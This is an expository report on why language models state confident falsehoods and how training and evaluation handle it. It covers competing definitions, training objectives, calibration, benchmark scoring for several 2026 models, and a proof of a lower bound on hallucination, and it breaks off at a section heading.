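# Why extrinsic hallucination persists in language models and how training signals can target it

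## What extrinsic hallucination is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities fitted to a very large body of writing. Much of what it writes is true, but some is false or invented and just as fluent. Researchers call this failure hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for "confident, plausible falsehoods". In extrinsic hallucination, a model makes a claim that neither the text it learned from nor the established record supports. For example, a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist, and the model invents a full date.

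Remedies for extrinsic hallucination include search tools and training methods that reward a model for admitting ignorance or for making claims that pass a check. How well the training methods work depends partly on the definition of hallucination, which varies among researchers.

### Two uses of the term

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a favorable word for filling in the missing detail of a low-resolution image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine translation researchers later used it for an error in which the translation has no connection to the source sentence.

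The older sense of "extrinsic" comes from work on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by neural networks and one by the journalist. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every span of words that the article did not support. A span was intrinsic if it garbled something in the article and extrinsic if it had no basis there. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong.

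Some extrinsic hallucinations were correct. One article described the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and a GPT model trained on such summaries wrote that it was the 2016 election. The year is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination under this definition. (The same summary calls the candidate Zac Goldwin, and no such MP exists.) Maynez and colleagues accepted additions like the year if they were true and improved the summary. Ji and colleagues extended the definition to text generation in general. They call output extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it, and they note that such output "is not always erroneous".

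This definition requires a source document, which people often don't supply when they ask a chat assistant a question. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" for statements that were non-factual or impossible to verify, and no longer for helpful true additions. In *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Weng (2024) then replaced the source document with the training data, so that a model's output should be grounded in the text it was trained on. Because searching all of that text for every answer is impractical, she treats it as a stand-in for world knowledge and asks that claims be verifiable against that knowledge. She adds that a model should say so when it does not know the answer.

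*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination more strictly, as output inconsistent with the training data, and treats whether the output is true of the world as a separate matter, called factuality. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data, but its experiments check claims against retrieved documents, much as Weng's shortcut suggests.

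Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still use the older definition, which classifies content as extrinsic by its relation to a source. A reported fall in "extrinsic hallucination" can therefore mean that a model produces fewer falsehoods, or only that it makes fewer additions to a document, some of which are true.

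From here on, this report uses "extrinsic hallucination" in the newer sense, to mean a factual claim stated as true that neither the training data nor established knowledge supports. An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the prompt or a document supplied with it.

A model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated, because the definition covers only claims "stated as true". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that the field should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters for training because a score that counts "I don't know" as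 a hallucination cannot show any benefit from teaching a model to abstain. Hedged claims are borderline cases. Liu and colleagues would judge "X is 70% likely", which makes a claim about a probability, but not "X is likely".

### Four test cases

"False", "unsupported" and "unfaithful" sound like near-synonyms, but they come apart in the following cases.

| Case | False? | Without support in the training data? | Unfaithful to a supplied document? | Extrinsic hallucination? |
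|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false birth date for an obscure person | Yes | Yes | No document | Yes |
| A lucky correct guess at the date | No | Yes | No document | No |
| A falsehood learned from bad training data | Yes | No | No document | No |
| A true claim that contradicts a supplied document | No | No | Yes | No (intrinsic) |

The older definition doesn't cover the standard example, a false birth date, because there is no document to compare it with. Under the newer definition, the specific claim needs support, even if the training data covers the topic. The data may well contain the right date but nothing that supports the date in the answer. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, traced models' errors back to large public text collections and found this pattern when models named the wrong college for a US senator. The correct college was commonly present in the collection.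 In other cases there may be no right answer to find. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The description is a hallucination because nothing supports it, even if no source denies that the bookshop exists. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. They classify claims as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen reference, and count only the false ones as hallucinations.

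In the lucky guess, the model produces a date in the same way, and the date happens to be right. Established knowledge supports it, so it is not an extrinsic hallucination, although a strict training-data test like that of Bang and colleagues would arguably still count it as one. This gap in the definition adopted here is hard to close in practice, because a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell a guess from a memory. A random guess is right about once in 365 tries for a day of the year, and once in four for a four-option exam question. Any reward for correct answers also rewards these guesses.

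Researchers disagree about whether a falsehood learned from training data counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues say that output supported by the training data is not hallucinated, even if it is false. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it matches what the model learned. Ravichander and colleagues count such errors as hallucinations and call them Type B. In their Type A errors, the correct fact was in the training data, and in Type C errors, neither the correct nor the incorrect fact was.

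Their evidence suggests that Type B is common in at least one domain. Models that write code sometimes import software packages that do not exist in the public Python index. For OLMo, the only one of the eight models examined whose training data is public, 28 of 73 such package names appeared in that data. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 appeared in a public web collection used in place of its training data, which Meta has not released. These counts probably overstate how often the data supported the error. Looking at a handful of matches, Ravichander and colleagues found names that belonged to a module in someone's own project or to a function in another package. The data contained those names without claiming that anyone could install packages called that, so many of these errors would still be extrinsic hallucinations by the definition used here.

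Learned and invented falsehoods also need different remedies. A model that has absorbed a falsehood from many pages may have no internal sign of doubt that could prompt it to abstain, so correcting the falsehood requires better data or an outside source. Measurements rarely distinguish between the two kinds. A verifier (a program or model that checks an answer against evidence) that compares answers with web pages, like the one Chen and colleagues use, will reject both.

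*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a true claim that contradicts a document. The prompt states that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998. This answer is correct and supported by the model's training data, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it is unfaithful to the prompt. Whether this is a problem depends on the task, since a summary should follow its document, while a person checking facts would prefer the correction. A reward based only on truth would fully reward this answer, so training against extrinsic hallucination does not automatically train against the intrinsic kind.

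### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own objective. Whether a claim is true affects training in each stage only to the extent that that stage's objective reflects it.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities, so as to maximise

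$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x^t \mid x^{<t}),$$

where $x^t$ is the token at position $t$, $x^{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns with those parameters. Suppose a web page reads "she was born in 1921" and the model gave "1921" a probability of 2% at that point. The update pushes the figure up. It pushes just as hard if the page has the year wrong. Truth enters only through the text, to the extent that the text is true and consistent, and Chen and colleagues make the point that optimising next-token likelihood does not enforce factual correctness in what the model later writes. Maynez and colleagues had made a similar complaint about summarisation systems, whose word-by-word training did not necessarily reward faithfulness to the article.

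All training after pretraining is called post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that post-training should ideally remove the hallucinations that next-word prediction produces, but that it does not fully succeed.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or selected from a model's output, and train the model to imitate them. The objective is again next-token likelihood, now usually computed on the answer alone. Developers can choose true answers, including "I don't know", but the loss still measures only how closely the model matches the chosen wording, not whether the model had already learned the fact it states.

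Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a program has marked one answer as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against their probabilities in the starting model. To make pairs about factuality, Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, scored each by the percentage of its claims that were found to be correct, and paired the two with the widest gap in scores. They required the two answers to differ in length by less than 10%, because otherwise the model might learn to prefer a certain length instead of factual accuracy. Such pairs only rank one answer above the other, so the preferred answer may still contain false claims.

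In their usual forms SFT and DPO are offline: developers gather the answers once, before training begins. In online reinforcement learning the model writes fresh answers throughout training, a reward function gives each one a number, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The training therefore acts on the mistakes that the model makes now. In this setting the model is called the policy, and the standard objective is

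$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer generated by the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

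Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a particular date and "I don't know", and the starting model abstains 10% of the time. If training raises abstention to 50%, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the larger of their two models, so this large change in behaviour would reduce the reward by about 0.0005, when a good answer receives 1. Long answers accumulate more divergence, but at such settings the reward can easily outweigh the divergence penalty.

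The objective also has an exact solution, a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. If a correct date was three times as likely as "I don't know" and both get a reward of 1, the date remains three times as likely. Wrong dates, which get 0, become less likely relative to both, and with a small $\beta$ their probability at the optimum is close to zero. Real training runs only approximate this solution and usually stop well short of it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, stopped a run once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general usefulness.

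To pursue the objective, a training algorithm has to decide which answers were better than expected. Some algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues use, does without a critic. It samples $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i) - \mathrm{mean}\big[r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_n)\big]}{\mathrm{std}\big[r(x,y_1),\dots,r(x,y_n)\big]},$$

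that is, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one batch of answers can contribute to the change.

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages in this formula unchanged, so the reward for "I don't know" matters only relative to the rewards for the other answers in its group. If all $n$ answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward does not change the policy. Every token of an answer shares one advantage, so if a ten-sentence biography with one false date scores below the group's mean, training makes its nine true sentences less likely along with the false one.

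### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities assigned to claims and how often those claims prove true. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, the forecasts are calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them, and overconfident if it rains on only forty. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

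A language model can state a probability in words ("I am 70% sure"), or the probability can be implicit in the numbers it assigns to tokens or in how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Gumaan notes that a model may assign a high probability to a guess because of patterns in its training text, even if the guess is wrong. A calibrated model can still hallucinate, because if it states every claim it is 70% confident in without expressing doubt, about three in ten of those claims will be wrong. But calibration does make the effect of abstaining predictable. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, and is calibrated across that range, no more than about a fifth of its answers should be wrong.

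## How hallucination rates are measured and where models stand

Published hallucination rates all count false answers but divide that count by different totals. Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions, gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and declines to answer 6.

| Wrong answers divided by | Result | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 37% | How often someone who asks a question gets a false answer |
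| The 94 questions attempted | 39% | How often an answer, once given, is false |
| The 43 questions not answered correctly | 86% | How often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one |

The three figures also respond differently to training. If the model learns to decline 30 of the questions it used to get wrong, it errs on 7 of the 100 questions, and the third figure drops from 86% to 16%. If it instead learns the right answers to those 30 questions, it still errs on 7, but the third figure drops only to 54%, because the model gives false answers to 7 of the 13 questions it doesn't answer correctly. The third figure therefore mostly reflects willingness to guess, while the first two also improve a great deal when a model knows more.

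*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one accepted answer each. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports the share of correct answers among all questions and among those attempted. OpenAI later used "rate of hallucination" for errors as a share of all questions. By that measure, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 26%, and the older o4-mini scored 75%. Because gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and declined 52%, its errors were 54% of the questions it attempted and 33% of those it did not get right.

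PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), has about 14,000 questions on both famous and obscure subjects. Its original metric is the share of all questions for which the response contains an accepted answer. This counts "I don't know" as wrong, just like an invented name, so measuring a hallucination rate with PopQA requires a separate category for abstentions.

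The 86% in the table uses the denominator of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted, which leaves out correct answers. Readers who take the figure as the share of all answers that are false will greatly overestimate how often most models are wrong.

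### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, some true and some false, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses a lot of information. The usual method has a model split the answer into atomic claims, which are statements with one piece of information each. "Born in Lyon in 1921, she discovered two catalysts and won a national medal" contains four: the birthplace, the year, the catalysts and the medal. For each claim, a search step retrieves passages from a reference source, and a judging model checks whether the passages support it. If they support every claim but the medal, the sentence scores 75%.

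*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) established this approach, using biographies as the test and Wikipedia as the reference. A model's basic score is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over the prompts it did not decline. Human annotators found support for only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. A model can raise its score by writing only about famous people, since declined prompts are left out of the average, or by writing one safe sentence about each person.

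*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extends the method to other kinds of writing. It extracts only claims that someone could verify, rewriting each so that it makes sense alone ("she" becomes the person's name), and checks them against Google search results. It also makes short answers pay for what they leave out. If an answer has $n$ verifiable claims, of which $s$ are supported, and $K$ is the number of claims expected for that kind of prompt (the median across the models' answers), then

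$$P=\frac{s}{n},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{s}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

With $K=20$, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision $P$ of 0.8, a recall $R_K$ of 0.4 and a score of 0.53. An answer with only one claim, which is supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.05, so it scores about 0.10. Developers have since also used VeriScore as a training reward.

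Both methods have trouble with vague claims, such as that the chemist was "influential", because no passage can confirm or refute them. A method that keeps such claims must find some way to judge them, while one that drops them lets a model avoid checking by writing vaguely. The measured error rate also depends on how an answer is split into claims. If "she was a chemist" and "she was a scientist" count as separate claims, a false date in the same answer makes up a smaller share of the total.

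Checking claims against Wikipedia can also mark a true claim as unsupported, because Wikipedia has little or nothing on most obscure people. The label means only that the retrieved passages did not support the claim, and other established sources may still support it.

The judging model's mistakes matter more as the models it evaluates improve. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of claims, whether they are true or false. A model whose claims are 90% true will score about 86%, which is tolerable. A model whose claims are 98% true will score about 93%, so its reported error rate is nearly 7% when the real one is 2%, and most of the claims flagged as hallucinations are actually true.

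Even when a claim-level hallucination rate is accurate, the share of answers containing an error can be much higher. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, about a third of 20-claim answers contain at least one false claim.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience avoids most of these problems by asking short questions with known answers. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science. Models answer each question once, without tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company uses a panel of three judges for some of its other benchmarks to reduce bias towards a judge's own model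 family. AA-Omniscience has only one judge, but checking responses against a reference answer leaves less room for bias than judging their quality would.

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a set of 6,000 questions with v1.1 in October. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on v1.1.

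Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the benchmark has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Declining costs nothing. Write $C$ for accuracy, $I$ for errors as a percentage of all questions, $N$ for the net score and $H$ for the hallucination rate as a fraction. Then

$$N=C-I,\qquad H=\frac{I}{100-C},$$

and any two of these figures give the other two. Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Solving for accuracy gives $C=(N+100H)/(1+H)=65/1.11$, or about 59%. About 5% of its answers are therefore wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 37%.

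### Results in late 2026

The table applies this arithmetic to several leading models. Figures in italics are calculated from the published ones, so rounding can shift them by a few points and a row may not add up to exactly 100. Brackets show the reasoning-effort setting. The v1 figures come from results that Artificial Analysis displayed in April 2026 and September, and the v1.1 figures were current at the start of November.

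| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | v1 | 57% | *37%* | *6%* | *86%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1 | 67% | *24%* | *9%* | *73%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | *22%* | *10%* | *69%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | v1.1 | *at most 66%* | *at most 18%* | *at least 16%* | *at most 53%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | *59%* | *5%* | *37%* | 11% |
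| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | v1.1 | *at most 48%* | *2–4%* | *at least 50%* | 4% |

The bounds for Opus 5.5 and Argon follow from the published top-three lists. Argon, for example, is not in the top three for net score, so its net score is at most 46, which limits how high its accuracy can be. GPT-5.5 has the same figures as the invented model at the start of this section.

OpenAI's newest models fall between the two extremes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If that ranking still includes Fable 5.1, Astra answers at least 68% of the questions correctly and at most about 19% incorrectly.

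Models that answer more questions correctly do not generally abstain more. Of the models in the table tested on v1.1, Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly and declines the fewest. This is partly because a model with more right answers has fewer questions left to decline. But Fable 5.1 also gives a false answer to about 69% of the questions it fails to get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2025) found the same tendency when the benchmark launched. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, had the lowest such rate, 28%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, second and third in accuracy, had rates more than three times as high.

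In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is tiny for a modern model. A model can reach 1% only if it declines or partially answers nearly every question it doesn't get right. OpenAI suggests this may be easier for a small model, because a model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

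A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model rarely misleads people. A model that answered only 20 of 100 questions correctly and had Haiku's 28% hallucination rate would give wrong answers to about 22 of the other 80. Fable 5.1 gives about as many wrong answers per 100 questions, but far more right ones.

Comparing Carbon with GPT-5.5 is more useful for designing a training method. Their accuracy is similar, at 59% and 57%, but Carbon gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5.5 gave 37. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on different question sets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can evidently vary separately. Carbon's caution still has a drawback, since it answered about 9 fewer questions correctly per 100 than Fable 5.1. The scores alone don't show how many of the declined questions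 Carbon could have answered correctly.

Differences of a point or two in these rankings mean little. With 3,000 questions asked once each, an accuracy of 68% has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.7 points. The gap in hallucination rate between Carbon and Fable 5.1 is many times larger than sampling error could explain.

These figures are independent in that Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. But it is not entirely separate from the developers, having launched a different benchmark with Google DeepMind in November. Outsiders also had difficulty checking its results for Carbon at first, because Google had given access only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

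Developers' own figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini is the share of all SimpleQA questions that the model answered wrongly, so it cannot be compared with Carbon's 11% on AA-Omniscience. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google describes Carbon as more transparent and honest, partly on the basis of a test for "unsupported claims". That test may count false facts, or it may count the model's false reports about its own work, which are a different failure. In independent results on AA-Omniscience, Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% is higher than the 4% for Argon, the model Google announced shortly before it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

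### What web search changes

All the AA-Omniscience results are for models answering from memory. Many assistants can search the web, which greatly improves accuracy on questions whose answers are easy to find. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues measured GPT-4o without search at 38% correct and 61% incorrect, with 1% declined. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% correct for a version of GPT-4o built to search. The remaining 10% includes both errors and abstentions, so the error rate with search was at most 10%. Both figures come from OpenAI and both models are old, but the effect is clearly large.

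Search mainly supplies missing knowledge and doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to abstain. For example, the model with 57 right answers, 37 wrong and 6 declined would get 90 right if search found the answers to 33 of the 43 questions it missed. If it treated the other 10 as before, it would answer about 9 wrongly and decline 1. Its errors would fall from 37% of all questions to about 9%, but its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience definition would still be about 86%. Users would see far fewer false answers but get no more warning of them than before.

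SimpleQA probably overstates how much search helps, because it includes only questions whose answers people had already found on the web. OpenAI says that some models score nearly 100% on such tests but that accuracy is lower in real use, because some questions are ambiguous, depend on unavailable information, or require more reasoning than a small model can do. If a user asks what a nonexistent bookshop has in stock, a search engine can't find the answer, so the model still has to decline, just as it would without search.

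Search can also fail on questions that do have answers. A model may answer from memory instead of searching. It may find a page that is wrong or that is about someone else with the same name. It may also find the right page but add details that aren't there, such as a birth year when the page gives only a birthplace.

A citation helps a reader catch such additions only if someone opens the source, and graders don't always do so. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis runs offline, the instructions tell the judging model to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but not whether the cited source confirms the claim, so an invented reference in the right format could pass.

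## Why pretraining on true text still produces false claims

Errors in training data cause some hallucinations, but a model that learned only from true text would still make false claims. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often it would do so. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The proof concerns base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no post-training. (Kalai and colleagues blame the false claims that survive post-training mainly on how developers grade models, which is a separate argument.)

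Any proof that pretraining on true text produces false claims has to allow for models that never make one, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites random passages of its error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues exclude these models with the premise that pretraining makes a model calibrated, meaning that it writes likely and unlikely texts about as often as the source of its training text does.

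### Generating and classifying

The argument starts by dividing all plausible texts into valid texts $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$, where an error is a text that contains at least one falsehood. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training source produces a text $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and never produces an error. The model produces $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$.

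Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a different task, which they call "Is it valid?". A classifier receives a text and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the texts come from the training source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors, and labels every other text an error. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of texts that it labels wrongly, then by their Theorem 1

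$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often the training source does. The ratio $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is usually small because most facts have many more false versions than true ones.

Suppose the plausible texts are statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, plus "I don't know". The source mentions each person equally often and never says "I don't know". There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It writes about the other 200 people as often as the source does, but picks their dates at random. Each statement about them has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier labels all 200 true statements about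 them as errors. These make up 20% of the source's texts and 10% of all the texts in the task.

| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | $\delta$ | Lower bound from Theorem 1 | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the 200 unseen dates | 20% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Recites only the 800 it has seen | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows all 1,000 birthdays | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

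In their MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make similar checks on models that never err.

The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold has weight $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ in the classification task, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the error rate above the threshold is at least twice the misclassification rate there. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are true texts that it labels as errors. In the example, the source produces such texts 20% of the time. A calibrated model has to write texts from below the threshold just as often. Each of them has probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the true ones have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, and false texts make up the rest of the 20%.

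A model that makes no errors must therefore either have a large $\delta$ or classify nearly every text correctly, which for birthdays means having learned nearly all of them.

### Why pretraining keeps $\delta$ small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over texts from the source. Suppose a model writes texts above the threshold 90% of the time, but the source produces them only 80% of the time. If we multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor $s$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ at $s=1$ is $0.9-0.8=0.1$, so reducing $s$ a little reduces the loss. The loss keeps falling as $s$ decreases until the model also writes these texts 80% of the time. The size of the slope at $s=1$ is $\delta$, so a model at a minimum of the loss has $\delta=0$, as long as its parameters allow this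 kind of adjustment.

The two models in the table with a large $\delta$ both have an infinite loss because they give zero probability to true statements that the source produces. But if the loss were measured only on the training set, the reciting model would do extremely well, since it has seen every text there. The argument therefore assumes that pretraining produces a model that also predicts new text from the same source.

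The evidence that real base models are calibrated is indirect. OpenAI cites a multiple-choice exam on which the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, though reinforcement learning later weakened the match. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites the same result but notes that calibration over exam options differs from calibration over generated statements. One could estimate $\delta$ by comparing the shares of training texts and generated texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, but Kalai and colleagues report no such measurement for a large model. Still, a small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, because even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it.

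OpenAI considers writing one word at a time statistically irrelevant to hallucination, because next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts. A popular explanation holds that word-by-word writing causes hallucination because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date. But a system that produced entire documents at once would also hallucinate if its developers trained it to match the same distribution, although particular architectures can add further errors.

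### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 gives a number only once we know how often the classifier fails. To work this out, Kalai and colleagues define "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of options and independently of the answers to all other questions, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

If the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the model's probabilities can't depend on what the answer is. The classification task gives a person's true date as much weight as all the wrong dates combined, so on average the classifier gets half of the total weight for that person wrong, however the model distributes its probabilities. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least the total probability of the facts missing from the training data.

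Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. No one can count it directly because it concerns what isn't in the data, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the share of examples that appear exactly once. If you remove one example from the data, it will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of such examples therefore approximates how often a fresh example would be new.

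About 1,610 random mentions of the 1,000 people would leave 200 of them unmentioned, so the next mention would have a 20% chance of being someone new. About 320 people would appear exactly once, and 320 is also about 20% of 1,610.

The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, applies this estimate to training data. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Abstentions don't count as answers. The rate is a share of mentions, not people. If 80 of 100 birthday mentions are of Einstein's and the other 20 are each of a different person's, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate likewise depends on how often each question comes up.

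Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 in the numerator counts the two valid responses to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know".

Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier bound of this kind in 2024, for models that write without a prompt and data without abstentions. Under stronger assumptions about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts, their simplest version takes the singleton rate and subtracts miscalibration, $7/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training documents, and 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. That ratio is tiny for claims with many details, such as who ate what, where and why, but for birthdays it is 1/364. The last term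 is then 82%, which makes the bound negative when the singleton rate is 20%, so the newer theorem is a large improvement for birthdays.

A calibrated model still produces false claims when its training data contains abstentions. Suppose the source answers questions about a certain group of people 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. The model copies these proportions, so when asked for the birthday of someone in the group whose birthday it never saw, it declines 10% of the time and makes up a date 90% of the time. The abstentions in the text reflect what the writers knew, but the model needs to abstain based on what it has learned itself.

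### The bound for birthdays

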